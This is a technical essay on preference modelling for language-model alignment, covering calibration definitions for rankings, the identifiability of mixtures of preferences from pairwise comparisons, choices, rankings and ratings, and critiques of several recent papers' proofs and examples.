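Full-rank calibration implies pairwise calibration and top-k calibration for every k, because adding up correct probabilities for complete rankings gives correct probabilities for any part of them. Neither implies full-rank calibration in return, except top-k calibration when k is one less than the number of items, because the one remaining item must come last.

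Sub-k and top-k calibration generally don't imply each other. To prove that a model can be sub-k but not top-k calibrated, Thies and colleagues move probability towards one ranking and its exact reverse, much as in the polarised population. Their construction works for pairs, where the changes cancel. For k of three or more, the printed version balances only one ordering of the chosen items, but the definition requires balancing all of them, so the general claim needs a fuller proof.

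One of their counterexamples uses an evenly spread population. The table renames the items A, B and C and adds the first-choice share.

| Outcome | True share | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| C, B, A | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Each of the other four rankings | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| A over B, A over C, B over C | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| B first | 1/3 | 1/6 |

The prediction is an even mixture of the polarised and evenly spread populations. It matches every pairwise share but gets the share of every complete ranking wrong, and it predicts only half the true share of people who like B best. In another of their examples, the prediction gives a third each to the rankings ABC, BAC and CAB. This matches every first-choice share but puts the share who prefer A to B at two thirds, when the true share is a half.

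A Plackett–Luce model that matches the pairwise shares can still get first choices wrong. With equal scores, it matches every pairwise share in the polarised population but predicts that a third of people like B best, when nobody does.

### The word "calibration" covers two different tests

Like the weather forecaster's test, the definitions of Thies and colleagues let opposite errors cancel, while the squared error of Halpern and colleagues does not. A simple formula connects the two approaches. Let p̂ be the predicted share on a pair, p the true share, and p̄ the average true share over all pairs with the same prediction. Then

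average of (p̂ − p)² = average of (p̂ − p̄)² + average of (p − p̄)²

The cross term disappears because p − p̄ averages to zero within each group. Sub-2 calibration requires only that the term containing p̂ − p̄ be zero. Perfect pairwise calibration requires both terms to be zero, so it implies sub-2 calibration, but the converse does not hold.

A model can be perfectly sub-2 calibrated and still have a large pairwise calibration error. Suppose everyone prefers the first response on half the pairs and the second on the other half. A model that predicts 50 percent every time is perfectly sub-2 calibrated, but it is off by 50 percentage points on every pair, which gives a pairwise calibration error of 0.25. The model has to learn to distinguish the pairs, because adjusting its probabilities after training would only give every pair the same new prediction.

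The pooled definition is easier to check because it needs only one observed outcome per case, so datasets with one ranking per person are enough. A single vote per pair is enough to compare ensembles by squared error, but not to determine how much of that error is noise.

The counterexamples above don't depend on pooling. In each of Thies and colleagues' two examples, both cases have the same true distribution, so there are no opposite errors to cancel. A model can match every pairwise share on every prompt and still be wrong about first choices.

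### How well calibrated are existing models?

Thies and colleagues tested several label-ranking methods, mainly on two real datasets. One contains 170 people's rankings of six German political parties, which cover 87 of the 720 possible orders. The other contains 602 rankings of 15 films, based on star ratings, which cover 260 of about 1.3 trillion possible orders.

They measured expected calibration error. To compute it, they sorted the predictions into bins by probability, compared each bin's average prediction with how often the outcome occurred, and averaged the gaps. This measure pools cases even more than the definitions in the table do, because it groups them by the predicted probability of a single outcome.

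The methods were:

- a Plackett–Luce model with scores predicted by a neural network;
- a Mallows model, which assumes that rankings become less likely the more pairs they order differently from a central ranking;
- a classifier that treats each complete ranking as a separate category;
- a separate classifier for each pair of items;
- a Plackett–Luce model fitted to the pairwise classifiers' predictions.

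The pairwise classifiers had the best calibration on pairs. Converting their predictions into a Plackett–Luce model, to get probabilities for complete rankings, made calibration poor even on pairs. So the problem wasn't only that pairwise data don't determine full rankings. Reducing the predictions to one score per item also distorted the pairwise predictions themselves. The ordinary Plackett–Luce and Mallows models were generally poorly calibrated, and the ranking classifier's results varied.

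The comparison has some weaknesses. The researchers recalibrated the pairwise classifiers after training but don't mention doing so for the other methods, so recalibration may explain part of the classifiers' lead. With five-fold cross-validation, each test on the political data used only 34 people, which is few to divide among bins.

Calibration error is also hard to measure on long rankings. Nearly all of the 1.3 trillion possible film rankings have a probability close to zero, so even a bad model's predictions differ little from the observed frequencies. The researchers therefore counted only the rankings that made up 95 percent of those observed, but the measured error for complete film rankings stayed close to zero. They recommend checking pairs first and testing longer rankings only if the error on pairs is acceptable. An error above about 0.1 on pairs shows that a model is badly calibrated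 for longer rankings.

They also tested reward models of the kind used in RLHF on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, where each question has four candidate responses, one of them correct. They converted each model's four scores into Plackett–Luce probabilities and measured calibration error in ten bins. The printed formula divides each raw score by their sum, which could produce negative probabilities, so the code presumably exponentiates the scores first.

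Better-calibrated models also tended to be more accurate. The correlation was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. The researchers suggest it may be weaker for the last two because one small mistake can make an otherwise good answer wrong.

These results concern confidence in a correct answer, not shares of people. They also show that a reward model can pass the pooled test even if it can't tell a good answer from a bad one. A model that gives all four responses the same score assigns each a 25 percent chance of being correct. Exactly one response in four is correct, so its calibration error is zero.

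## How much do choices and rankings reveal about who wants what?

An ensemble can match every share that developers measure even if none of its reward functions resembles any person's preferences. This is sometimes harmless, but it matters when the system asks a user for a preference and then answers using the reward function that fits them best, because that function has to predict what else the same person would like. Developers then need to know the actual mix of rankings behind the shares. The data identify this mix if, no matter how many people answer, no other mix could have produced the same data.

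Economists have worked on this problem since Block and Marschak's 1959 report *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*. In their random utility model, which requires no assumptions about scores, someone draws a ranking at random and picks the highest-ranked option available. Drawing a random annotator from a population works the same way if each annotator has a fixed ranking without ties that doesn't depend on which options are offered.

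### Three responses

Suppose developers show the slate of A, B and C to some people and each of the three pairs to others. Different people can see different slates, as long as each slate goes to a random sample of the same population. Anyone who picks B from the pair B and C must rank the responses A, B, C; B, A, C; or B, C, A. Anyone who picks B from all three must hold one of the last two rankings. Subtracting leaves the first:

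share ranking A, B, C = share picking B from {B, C} − share picking B from {A, B, C}

Among the ten annotators, 30 percent pick B over C and 30 percent pick B from all three, so subtracting shows that nobody ranks the responses A, B, C. Relabelling the responses gives the share of annotators with each of the other five rankings. For A, C, B, the subtraction is 70 percent minus 30 percent, which gives the correct 40 percent. The same method also recovers the 30 percent who rank them B, C, A and the 30 percent who rank them C, B, A.

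Developers need both best-of-slate choices and pairs to do this, because with only one format they have nothing to subtract. The first choices supply the two numbers that the pairs don't determine.

### Testing whether people have fixed rankings

The subtraction can give a negative number. Suppose 50 percent of people pick A from A and B, but 60 percent pick A when C is also an option. The formula then gives −10 percent as the share of people who rank the responses C, A, B. No population with fixed rankings could choose like this, because adding a response can never raise the share of people who pick another one. It might happen if C is a clumsy version of A that makes A look good by comparison.

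With more responses the formula needs more terms. For four responses, the share of people who rank both A and B above C, and C above D, is

share picking C from {C, D} − share picking C from {A, C, D} − share picking C from {B, C, D} + share picking C from {A, B, C, D}

The first term counts everyone who prefers C to D. The next two subtract the people who also prefer C to A and those who also prefer C to B. Anyone who prefers C to all three has been subtracted twice, so the last term adds them back once.

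The general version takes a response x and a slate S containing x. For every slate that contains S, it adds the share of people picking x if the slate has an even number of extra responses, and subtracts that share if the number is odd. Economists call these sums Block–Marschak polynomials. If people have fixed rankings, each sum is the share of people who rank x above the rest of S and below everything outside S, so none can be negative. Falmagne proved the converse in 1978, that if none of the sums is negative, some mix of rankings reproduces the choices from every slate. Barberá and Pattanaik gave another proof in 1986, and Fiorini gave a short one in 2004.

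Falmagne's test is unusually complete. Checking pairwise shares alone as thoroughly is the hard problem behind the first theorem of Halpern and colleagues. But Falmagne's test needs choices from every slate, and ten responses form 1,013 slates of two or more. With small samples, some sums will also fall below zero by chance. A large negative value, however, would mean that there is no mix of fixed rankings to recover, because people's preferences depend on what else they see.

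### Four responses

Passing Falmagne's test shows that some mix of rankings fits the choices. It doesn't show that only one does. Turansick (2021), in *Identification in the Random Utility Model*, builds on a counterexample that Fishburn published in 1998:

| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Half the people rank | A, B, C, D | A, B, D, C |
| The other half rank | B, A, D, C | B, A, C, D |

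In both populations, people split evenly between A and B whenever a slate contains both. If it contains only one of them, everyone picks that one. When the slate is just C and D, people split evenly again. The two populations therefore make identical choices from every slate, even though they have no ranking in common.

Suppose A is a long religious answer, B a long secular one, C a short religious one and D a short secular one. Everyone prefers long answers. In the first population, people who want religion in a long answer also want it in a short one. In the second they don't, perhaps because they find a one-line religious answer glib. The choices show that people split evenly between the two long answers and evenly between the two short ones, but not whether the same people prefer the religious answer in both pairs.

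Suppose the real population is the first, but developers train an ensemble that reproduces the second. The ensemble matches every choice from every slate. A user who asks for A gets the reward function that ranks the responses A, B, D, C. If she later needs a short answer, the system gives her D, although she prefers C. Every other user gets the wrong short answer too.

Choices from every slate solve the problems in the previous section. They include the first-choice shares, so an ensemble that matches them can't leave out a popular response. They also determine how well several responses do together. The only missing information is how the same person's choices from different slates are related.

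Full rankings distinguish Fishburn's two populations, because half the people in the first report the ranking A, B, C, D and nobody in the second does. Asking people to rank only their top two options wouldn't be enough, because in both populations half would answer "A, then B" and half "B, then A".

Different sets of rankings can produce the same choice shares. Suppose equal numbers of people hold two rankings that share the same top responses but order both those and the remaining responses differently. Swapping the lower parts of the two rankings creates two new rankings but leaves every choice share unchanged, because people's choices from a slate that includes any of the top responses depend only on the upper part of their ranking, and their choices from any other slate depend only on the lower part.

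Turansick proves that a mix is ambiguous exactly when it contains two such rankings. Each part needs at least two responses to have more than one order, so the problem can arise only with four or more responses.

It is also common. If every possible ranking of four or more responses has at least a few supporters, some pair of rankings will allow a swap, a result Turansick credits to McClellon. A mix of rankings of four responses has 23 free numbers, but choices from every slate supply only 17. With ten responses, the mix has more than 3.6 million free numbers, and the choices supply 4,097.

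Turansick shows that with four or more responses, choices never determine the mix of rankings, even when they fit a Plackett–Luce model exactly. Suppose there are four responses, A, B, C and D, and people pick equally often among the responses in any slate drawn from them. A population spread evenly over all 24 rankings would choose this way. So would a population in which nobody ranks the responses A, B, C, D or B, A, D, C, and the rankings A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D are each twice as common as in the even spread. The Plackett–Luce scores are unique in this case only because the model assumes how the choices relate to one another.

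Researchers can restore uniqueness by restricting the rankings people may hold. Apesteguia, Ballester and Lu assume that the responses have a known order, such as from most religious to most secular, and that people can be lined up so that each pairwise preference changes at most once along the line, always in the direction of the known order. Only Fishburn's first population satisfies this if the known order is A, B, C, D, and only his second does if it is A, B, D, C. The same choices therefore lead to opposite conclusions depending on the order the researcher supplies. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) describes another restriction, Suleymanov's branching independence, which picks out exactly one mix for any choices that pass Falmagne's test, though that mix may not be correct.

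### One choice among three

Reward models make a different kind of assumption. They relate responses to each other, so that what someone chooses on one prompt says something about what they would choose on another. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, study a simple case. Each response has known features, such as its relevance or style, and each annotator's score for it is a weighted sum:

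score = β₁ × (feature 1) + β₂ × (feature 2) + …

The weights β are an annotator's tastes, and they vary across the population. Given their scores, annotators choose with Plackett–Luce probabilities, which economists call logit choice. The aim is to recover the distribution of tastes from a very large number of people who each answer one question.

If that question is a pairwise comparison, it can't be done. Suppose the only feature is religious content, with a value of 1 for A, 0 for C and −1 for B. In a divided population, half the people have a taste of +2 and half −2. In an indifferent population, everyone has a taste of 0 and picks at random.

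| Share of people who pick | Divided | Indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | (98% + 2%)/2 = 50% | 50% |
| A over C | (88% + 12%)/2 = 50% | 50% |
| C over B | (88% + 12%)/2 = 50% | 50% |
| A from all three | 44% | 33% |
| C from all three | 12% | 33% |
| B from all three | 44% | 33% |

The published proof uses the fact that the logistic function σ satisfies σ(x) + σ(−x) = 1. On any pair, each person with a taste of +2 therefore cancels out someone with a taste of −2, whatever the feature values. More pairs, prompts or people wouldn't reveal the division, but a single slate of three responses would, because the divided population rarely picks the middle one.

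The cancellation also affects populations that aren't evenly balanced, because pairwise choices show only how much more common each taste is than its opposite. Suppose that in one population 60 percent of people have a taste of +2 and 40 percent have a taste of −2, while in another 20 percent have a taste of +2 and 80 percent have a taste of 0. Every pairwise share is the same in both, though developers might build two models for the first population and one for the second. The slate of three does distinguish them, since 12 percent of the first population and 29 percent of the second pick C.

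For the positive half of their result, Chidambaram and colleagues restate a theorem by Fox, Kim and colleagues (2011), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*. One choice per person identifies the distribution of tastes if:

- each slate has at least three responses;
- the features of each response can take any value in some region around zero;
- people's tastes are independent of the features of the responses they see;
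- extreme tastes are rare enough that the averages of β, β², β³ and so on determine the distribution.

The last of these is the Carleman condition. It requires every m_l, the average of |β|^l, to be finite and the sum of m_l^(−1/l) over all l to be infinite. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions all satisfy it.

A sketch with one feature shows why the third response makes such a difference. On a pair whose features differ by a small amount t, the share of people who pick the response with more of the feature is

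1/2 + (average β) t/4 − (average β³) t³/48 + …

Only odd powers of β appear. The even powers, which measure how spread out tastes are, never enter. Now take three responses with feature values t, 0 and −t. The share who pick the middle one is

1/3 − (average β²) t²/9 + (average β⁴) t⁴/36 − …

The even powers appear here, and the odd powers appear in the difference between the shares of the two outer responses. By varying t near zero, a researcher with unlimited data could work out every average and therefore the whole distribution. With several features, the same argument applies along each direction.

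The theorem assumes unlimited data and gives no sample size. The higher averages come from tiny curvatures in the choice shares, which are hard to measure. The average of β² should be much easier to estimate, and it is enough to distinguish the divided population from the indifferent one. In a simulation that included two exactly opposite personality types, Chidambaram and colleagues found that their training method generally did better with slates of three than with pairs.

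Two of the other conditions are doubtful in practice. Developers don't usually know which features people care about. If annotators write their own prompts, their tastes are also unlikely to be independent of what they see, since religious people, for example, probably ask more religious questions. Chidambaram and colleagues list the extension beyond linear scores as an open problem.

### Why this doesn't contradict Fishburn's example

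In Fishburn's example, even choices from slates of three and four were not enough to determine the mix of rankings. The example has four fixed responses and allows any ranking of them, so a person's choice between C and D can be unrelated to their choice between A and B. In the linear model, both choices depend on the same tastes.

Two features, length and religious content, can describe the four answers. The long religious answer A is (1, 1), B is (1, −1), C is (0, 1) and D is (0, −1). A differs from B exactly as C differs from D, so anyone who scores A above B must also score C above D, a condition that only Fishburn's first population meets.

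The model's structure rules out the second population, even though the choices do not. If religious users find short religious answers glib, a linear model with strong tastes can still match the choices from every slate of these four responses almost perfectly, while getting everyone's preference between the short answers wrong. A third feature for the combination of length and religious content would allow for both populations, but someone would have to think of adding it. Turansick writes that identification makes predictions accurate only "up to the choice of model".

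Other assumptions can make even pairwise choices informative. Suppose the population consists of two groups, each with its own Bradley–Terry scores. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that pairwise choices then identify both groups' scores and sizes for almost all scores. This takes at least five responses, because two groups have 2(m − 1) + 1 free numbers for m responses, and four responses give only six pairs to determine seven numbers.

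Two groups with exactly opposite tastes are one of the exceptions. Real groups will seldom be exact opposites, but when they are close to it, very different populations will produce nearly the same pairwise shares, and it could take a huge number of votes to tell those populations apart. This is most likely on contested prompts.

### How many groups can rankings reveal?

Counting full rankings gives the share of people who give each one. Researchers often want to explain those shares with a few groups of like-minded people, each following its own Plackett–Luce model. This mixture has far fewer numbers to estimate than a separate share for every ranking, and the groups may be easier to interpret. But the rankings may not be enough to identify the groups, because members of the same group can still give different rankings.

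Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, show that rankings of 2k − 1 or fewer responses can't always identify k groups. The smallest case has two groups and three responses. Suppose that B and C always have equal scores, so groups differ only in how often they put A first:

| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 70% of people, put A first 40% of the time | 80% of people, put A first 60% of the time |
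| Smaller group | 30% of people, put A first 80% of the time | 20% of people, put A first 20% of the time |

In both populations, A comes first in 52 percent of rankings, second in 29 percent and last in 19 percent. Since B and C are interchangeable, each of the six possible rankings has the same share in both populations. The same rankings could therefore lead someone to report a minority that loves A, if they fitted the first mixture, or a minority that dislikes A, if they fitted the second.

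The general proof uses the same trick. If every response but A has the same score, a group's rankings depend only on a list of m numbers, the chances that A lands in each of the m places. When m is 2k − 1, any 2k such lists are linearly dependent. Zhao and colleagues show that the dependence can have k positive and k negative terms. Moving the negative terms to the other side of the equation gives two different mixtures of k groups with identical rankings.

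They also prove that rankings of four or more responses always identify two groups. When there are m responses and m is at least six, rankings identify k groups, apart from rare exceptions, as long as k is at most ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋!. The brackets mean rounding down and the exclamation mark means factorial, so the limit grows quickly as m increases.

| Responses ranked | Some mixtures are ambiguous with | Proved identifiable |
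|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 or more groups | 1 group |
| 4 or 5 | 3 or more groups | 2 groups |
| 6 | 4 or more groups | 2 groups |
| 8 | 5 or more groups | Up to 6 groups, with rare exceptions |
| 10 | 6 or more groups | Up to 24 groups, with rare exceptions |

Halpern and colleagues trained ensembles of eight reward functions. Identifying eight Plackett–Luce groups on a single prompt without any exceptions would require annotators to rank at least 16 responses, and nobody has proved that 16 are enough. Ten are enough if rare exceptions are acceptable, but few people would carefully rank even ten chatbot answers.

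Zhao and colleagues point out that Gormley and Murphy ignored this problem in 2008, when they fitted four groups to Irish election data with five candidates and interpreted the groups as voting blocs. Four groups are too many for five candidates under the first theorem, and the result that allows rare exceptions applies only with six or more candidates. A different set of blocs might fit the votes equally well. An ensemble with a similar ambiguity could still be perfectly ranking-calibrated, but its developers shouldn't describe its members as the population's main schools of thought.

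Partial rankings can be enough for two groups. In *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019), Zhao and Xia prove that any of the following identifies them:

- each person's top three, in order;
- some people's top two, in order, and other people's pairwise comparisons;
- choices from slates of two, three and four;
- full rankings of sets of four responses.

First choices from the whole set combined with pairwise comparisons are not always enough to identify two groups. In general, if some people rank their top l₁ responses and others rank sets of l₂ responses, the data can't always identify k groups when l₁ + l₂ is at most 2k − 1. A first choice has l₁ = 1 and a pair has l₂ = 2, so the total is three, one short of the four needed for two groups. Asking for a second choice as well as a first raises the total to four.

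The third item on the list is consistent with the result that Plackett–Luce choices from every slate never determine the mix of rankings. Many mixes fit the choices, but only one of them comes from two Plackett–Luce groups, so assuming that model identifies the mix.

### Several answers from the same person

The results above that rely on choices treat each answer as if it came from a different, anonymous person. Pairwise comparisons become much more informative if the data record who gave each answer. In Fishburn's first population, everyone who prefers A to B also prefers C to D, while in the second, everyone who prefers A to B prefers D to C. Asking each person both questions is therefore enough to tell the populations apart.

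With three responses, a person's answers on all three pairs reveal their ranking. *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) likewise observes that when people choose between three options, their joint choices from the three pairs identify the distribution of preferences. With four responses, five comparisons are enough if each is chosen based on the previous answers. A person who wavers between answers would need more.

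Linked pairs also distinguish the two populations in the linear model. Each person chooses between A and C, and then between C and B. In the indifferent population, half the people choose the more religious response both times or the less religious one both times, compared with 79 percent (0.88² + 0.12²) in the divided population.

In fact, two linked comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of tastes. The derivation, which isn't in the paper by Chidambaram and colleagues, uses the same expansion as before. Write the logistic function as σ(x) = 1/2 + h(x), where h contains only odd powers of x. If two pairs differ in the feature by s and t, the share of people who pick the response with more of the feature both times is

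1/4 + (average of h(βs))/2 + (average of h(βt))/2 + average of h(βs)h(βt)

Each person's separate answers determine the middle two terms, and therefore the average of every odd power of β. The last term begins with (average β²)st/16. Because it is the product of two odd series, it contains the average of every even power of β, and none of the coefficients needed is zero. Together, the terms determine all the averages, as with slates of three. The derivation needs the same conditions on tastes and features. It also assumes that the random parts of the two answers are independent, which could fail if someone tries to be consistent.

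Chidambaram and colleagues claim in their abstract that pairwise comparisons are insufficient for any finite amount of data per user. Their proof covers only one comparison per user, and the derivation above shows that the broader claim is wrong in their own model. Slates of three options are necessary if each person answers a single question, or if the dataset doesn't record who answered what.

Recovering a particular person's tastes takes much more data than recovering the distribution of tastes. Chidambaram and colleagues note that each pair gives one linear equation for the person's feature weights, β, since the log-odds of the choice equal the difference in scores. Recovering β therefore takes at least as many sufficiently different pairs as there are features. Llama-3-8B represents a response with 4,096 numbers, so one person would have to make at least 4,096 comparisons. Even more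 would be needed in practice, because one answer to each pair isn't enough to determine the odds.

Knowing who gave each answer also helps show how strongly people feel. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that if there are at least two types of users, pairwise data without annotator information can't always show which response has the higher average reward. Suppose everyone's reward for A is 0.4 higher than for B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, about 60 percent of people then pick A. About 60 percent also pick A if the reward for A is 2.5 higher for 65 percent of people and 10 lower for the other 35 percent. A has the higher average reward in the first population, but B does in the second. This example treats the size of a reward gap as a measure of how much someone cares, which is questionable because a gap in the Bradley–Terry model measures only how consistently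 a person chooses.

Knowing who gave each answer helps even when developers want a single reward function. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies linear scores with logit choice. With this information, developers can weight people differently on different comparisons and so reach any weighted average of individual tastes, such as one that gives more weight to people with more at stake. If the answers are anonymous, developers can reach at most one of the tastes that the comparisons can distinguish by changing which comparisons they ask about.

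The obstacle is collecting several answers from each user. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) points out that a platform can struggle to do this even when it gathers many comparisons overall. A ranking partly avoids the problem, because a user who orders four responses provides six linked comparisons at once.

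## What can absolute ratings add, and when can they be trusted?

Ratings record how good a person finds each response and how far apart any two are, while a ranking gives only their order. But a 4 from one person may not mean the same as a 4 from another.

### Two forms of rating calibration

Matching a population's ratings can mean two things, and both require each reward function to give every response a grade on the annotators' scale, not just a score in arbitrary units.

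- **Separate rating calibration:** for each response and each grade, the total weight of the reward functions that give the response that grade equals the share of annotators who do.
- **Joint rating calibration:** for each list of grades covering the whole slate, such as "A: 4, B: 3", the total weight of the reward functions that give exactly that list equals the share of annotators who do.

Suppose half the annotators rate A at 4 and half at 2, while half rate B at 3 and half at 1. At least two very different populations fit this description:

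| | Half the people rate | The other half rate | Share who prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees on the order | A: 4, B: 3 | A: 2, B: 1 | 100% |
| People disagree on the order | A: 4, B: 1 | A: 2, B: 3 | 50% |

An ensemble could match each response's ratings perfectly and still be wrong about the pairwise share by 50 percentage points. Assuming the two sets of ratings are independent doesn't fix this, because it predicts that 75 percent prefer A, which is wrong for both populations. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. It ranges from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they share no outcome. The total variation between these two populations is 0 for each response's ratings taken separately and 1 for the joint ratings.

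A short derivation shows how much the separate distributions leave open. Choose any grade t. Everyone who rates A above t and B at t or below must prefer A, so

share who prefer A ≥ share rating A above t + share rating B at t or below − 1

With t = 3, this gives 50% + 100% − 100%, or 50 percent, the lower of the two figures in the table. The range can be wider. If a fifth of the people give A each grade from 1 to 5, and the same is true of B, everyone may rate the two equally, so that nobody prefers A. But 80 percent could also rate A one point above B, while the other 20 percent rate A at 1 and B at 5.

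Joint calibration closes this gap. Each person's ratings determine their ranking, so an ensemble that matches the joint ratings also matches the pairwise and first-choice shares, provided it treats tied ratings as people would. But joint calibration requires each annotator to rate several responses and the dataset to record which ratings came from the same person. For example, when Halpern and colleagues turned helpfulness ratings into comparisons, the conversion made sense only if the same person had rated both responses.

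The joint distribution is also much harder to estimate. With four responses and five grades, the separate distributions have 16 free parameters in total, while the joint distribution has 624. Developers with a few dozen annotators per prompt could realistically check only parts of it, such as the joint distribution of ratings for two responses at a time.

### When the majority and the average disagree

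Suppose that on a scale from 0 to 10, 60 percent of people rate A one point above B and 40 percent rate B five points above A. The majority prefers A, but B's average rating is 1.4 points higher (0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1). The pairwise votes would be the same if the minority rated B only one point above A, but then A would have the higher average.

An ensemble that votes in proportion to people's preferences doesn't need this information, because it only uses the share of people who prefer each response. The information matters when developers have to choose one default response or decide whether a prompt is too sensitive for sampling. In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, 90 percent of users slightly favour a response that the other 10 percent find offensive. Its reward is 1 for the 90 percent and −10 for the 10 percent, while the alternative has a reward of 0.5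 for everyone. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the offensive response gets 56 percent of votes, although its average reward is −0.1.

Comparisons also can't show whether people like both responses or dislike both, because adding ten points to all of someone's rewards doesn't change any of their choices. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of people's rewards ranks responses the same way whatever constant is added to each person's rewards. Comparisons therefore can't support a rule such as "choose the response that is best for the least satisfied group", since an added constant can change which group is least satisfied. Ratings could support such a rule, but only if zero meant the same thing to everyone.

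### Why anonymous comparisons can't recover the average

The same paper contains the result mentioned in the previous section, that anonymous comparisons can't always show which response has the higher average reward. One of its three proofs constructs populations with identical pairwise shares and different averages. Here is a small version for two responses, adapted from that proof:

| Share of people | How often they pick A | Reward for A minus reward for B |
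|---|---|---|
| 25% | 97% | +3.37 |
| 25% | 37% | −0.55 |
| 50% | 33% | −0.69 |

Overall, A receives half the votes, and its average reward is 0.36 higher than B's. Swapping A and B throughout the table leaves the vote evenly split but gives B the higher average.

Another proof keeps the average reward gap fixed while making most people indifferent. If everyone's reward for A is 1 higher than for B, 73 percent pick A. If instead 1 percent of people have a gap of 100 and the rest are indifferent, the average gap is still 1, but only 50.5 percent pick A. If that 1 percent prefer B by the same amount, 49.5 percent pick A. It would take thousands of votes to tell these last two populations apart, and the number grows without limit as the share of people with a preference shrinks. This argument covers any continuous model of how rewards lead to choices. It is weaker in one respect, since it rules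 out only a sample size that depends on the average rewards alone. In this example, unlimited votes would still give the right answer.

The remaining proof turns a learning algorithm into a voting rule by running it separately on each pair among three responses. It then applies a quantitative version of Arrow's theorem, which limits what voting rules can do if they compare only two candidates at a time.

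Standard methods instead recover the Borda count, which here is the chance that a random annotator prefers a response to a random alternative from the dataset. At the best fit, the model's predicted average win rate for each response equals the actual one, and raising a response's score always raises its predicted rate. With unlimited data, the scores therefore rank the responses by Borda count.

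This makes the result depend on which alternatives developers include. Suppose two groups are equally large. A has a reward of 6 for the first group and 3 for the second, B has 1 and 9, and C has 4 and 4, so B has the highest average reward. If A and B are equally common in the dataset and C makes up 2 percent of the responses, B's fitted score is higher than A's. If C makes up 4 percent, A's is higher, although nobody's opinion of A or B has changed.

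Shirali and colleagues checked how often this could happen using 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each answer option appeared as an alternative could change the Borda order for 306 questions and the winner for 136. However, they inferred each political group's rewards from the distribution of its members' answers, and had no reports of how strongly respondents felt.

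### How linked comparisons help

Developers can recover some of the missing information if they know who gave each answer. Suppose each person answers the same question twice, independently. The share of people who pick A both times is the average of p², where p is a person's chance of picking A. Subtracting the square of the average p gives the variance of p, which shows how much people differ. Shirali and colleagues use this to correct direct preference optimisation, the training method that skips the reward model. The correction is approximate because it uses the variance and ignores the rest of the distribution.

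They also found an exact method for when every group votes on each pair: discard all the votes except the unanimous ones. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of a unanimous vote for A over a unanimous vote for B are the product of the groups' individual odds, which is

exp(sum of the groups' reward gaps)

If we split the population in the table above into four equal groups, counting the 50 percent as two, their representatives vote unanimously for A about 4.2 times as often as for B, which correctly shows that A has the higher average. But only about one vote in twenty is unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, no training loss of this direct kind can use the non-unanimous votes and still guarantee the right answer.

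With three simulated groups that preferred different response lengths, reward models trained on unanimous votes agreed with the true average on 93.9 percent of test pairs, compared with 89.6 percent for standard training. The researchers redrew votes on each pair until all three groups agreed, which took more votes than standard training.

### Assuming that disagreement is symmetric

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) avoids the impossibility by assuming that people's rewards are spread symmetrically around the average. This means that for everyone who likes A more than average by some amount, someone else likes it less than average by the same amount.

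In the central proof, if the average reward gap between responses A and B is zero, symmetry makes the deviations cancel, and each response gets exactly half the votes. Increasing the gap in A's favour raises everyone's chance of picking A, so A wins a majority exactly when it has the higher average reward. The sign estimator therefore trains a reward model to rank the chosen response higher in as many votes as possible, without trying to match the probability of each vote.

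Aouad and colleagues also show how standard training distorts the average of people's tastes. In a linear model whose feature differences follow a normal distribution, it recovers a weighted average that gives less weight to people with strong preferences. Each person's weight is the typical variance of their answers, p(1 − p), where p is the probability that they pick option A. On a given pair, someone who picks at random contributes 0.25, while someone who picks A 97 percent of the time contributes about 0.03.

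In the tests in *The Sign Estimator*, GPT-4o-mini simulated 200 people from survey interviews and estimated how likely each person was to prefer either response in 43,834 pairs. The sign estimator reduced the angle between the estimated and true average tastes from 63 to 41 degrees. It also reduced the share of pairs where the two favored different responses from about 13 percent to under 8 percent. The simulated people didn't satisfy the symmetry assumption, which suggests that the method tolerates some asymmetry. But they disagreed only mildly, with preference probabilities differing by ten percentage points on average. On real human feedback, the method also predicted preferences better than standard training, according to the summary of the paper's ICML 2026 version.

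The assumption excludes cases where a majority mildly prefers one option and a minority strongly prefers the other. In one of the paper's examples, A's reward is 1 higher than B's for 70 percent of people, and the other 30 percent strongly prefer B. Standard training chooses A, although B has the higher average reward. The sign estimator would also choose A, because A gets at least 51 percent of the votes.

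The symmetry condition as printed is also slightly too weak. It requires each response's rewards to be symmetric, but the proof requires the gaps between responses to be symmetric. For example, A and B could have the same average reward across three equal groups, with the groups' rewards differing from that average by +1, 0 and −1 for A and by 0, −1 and +1 for B. Each response's rewards are symmetric, but the gaps between A and B are +1, +1 and −2. If everyone's reward for A then falls by 0.1, B has the higher average but A still wins 51 percent of the votes. The paper's linear model avoids this problem because its symmetry condition applies to all of a person's tastes together.

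If disagreement is symmetric, majority votes are enough to identify the response with the higher average, and strength ratings add nothing to that comparison. Ratings therefore matter most where there is reason to suspect a minority with intense preferences. The sign estimator produces only one ordering, so it can't replace an ensemble that has to reproduce the disagreement.

### Asking people how much they care

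The methods described so far infer the strength of a preference from how consistently someone chooses. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that this confuses certainty with importance. Nearly everyone prefers a response without an obvious spelling mistake to the same response with one, and nearly everyone prefers correct medical information to dangerous advice. The Bradley–Terry model therefore treats the two improvements as equally large.

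Their impossibility proof concerns one developer's preferences across prompts, not those of a population. In it, two language models differ on only two prompts, and each is better on one. Comparing responses shows which model is better on each prompt but not which prompt matters more, so two developers could give identical comparisons and want different models.

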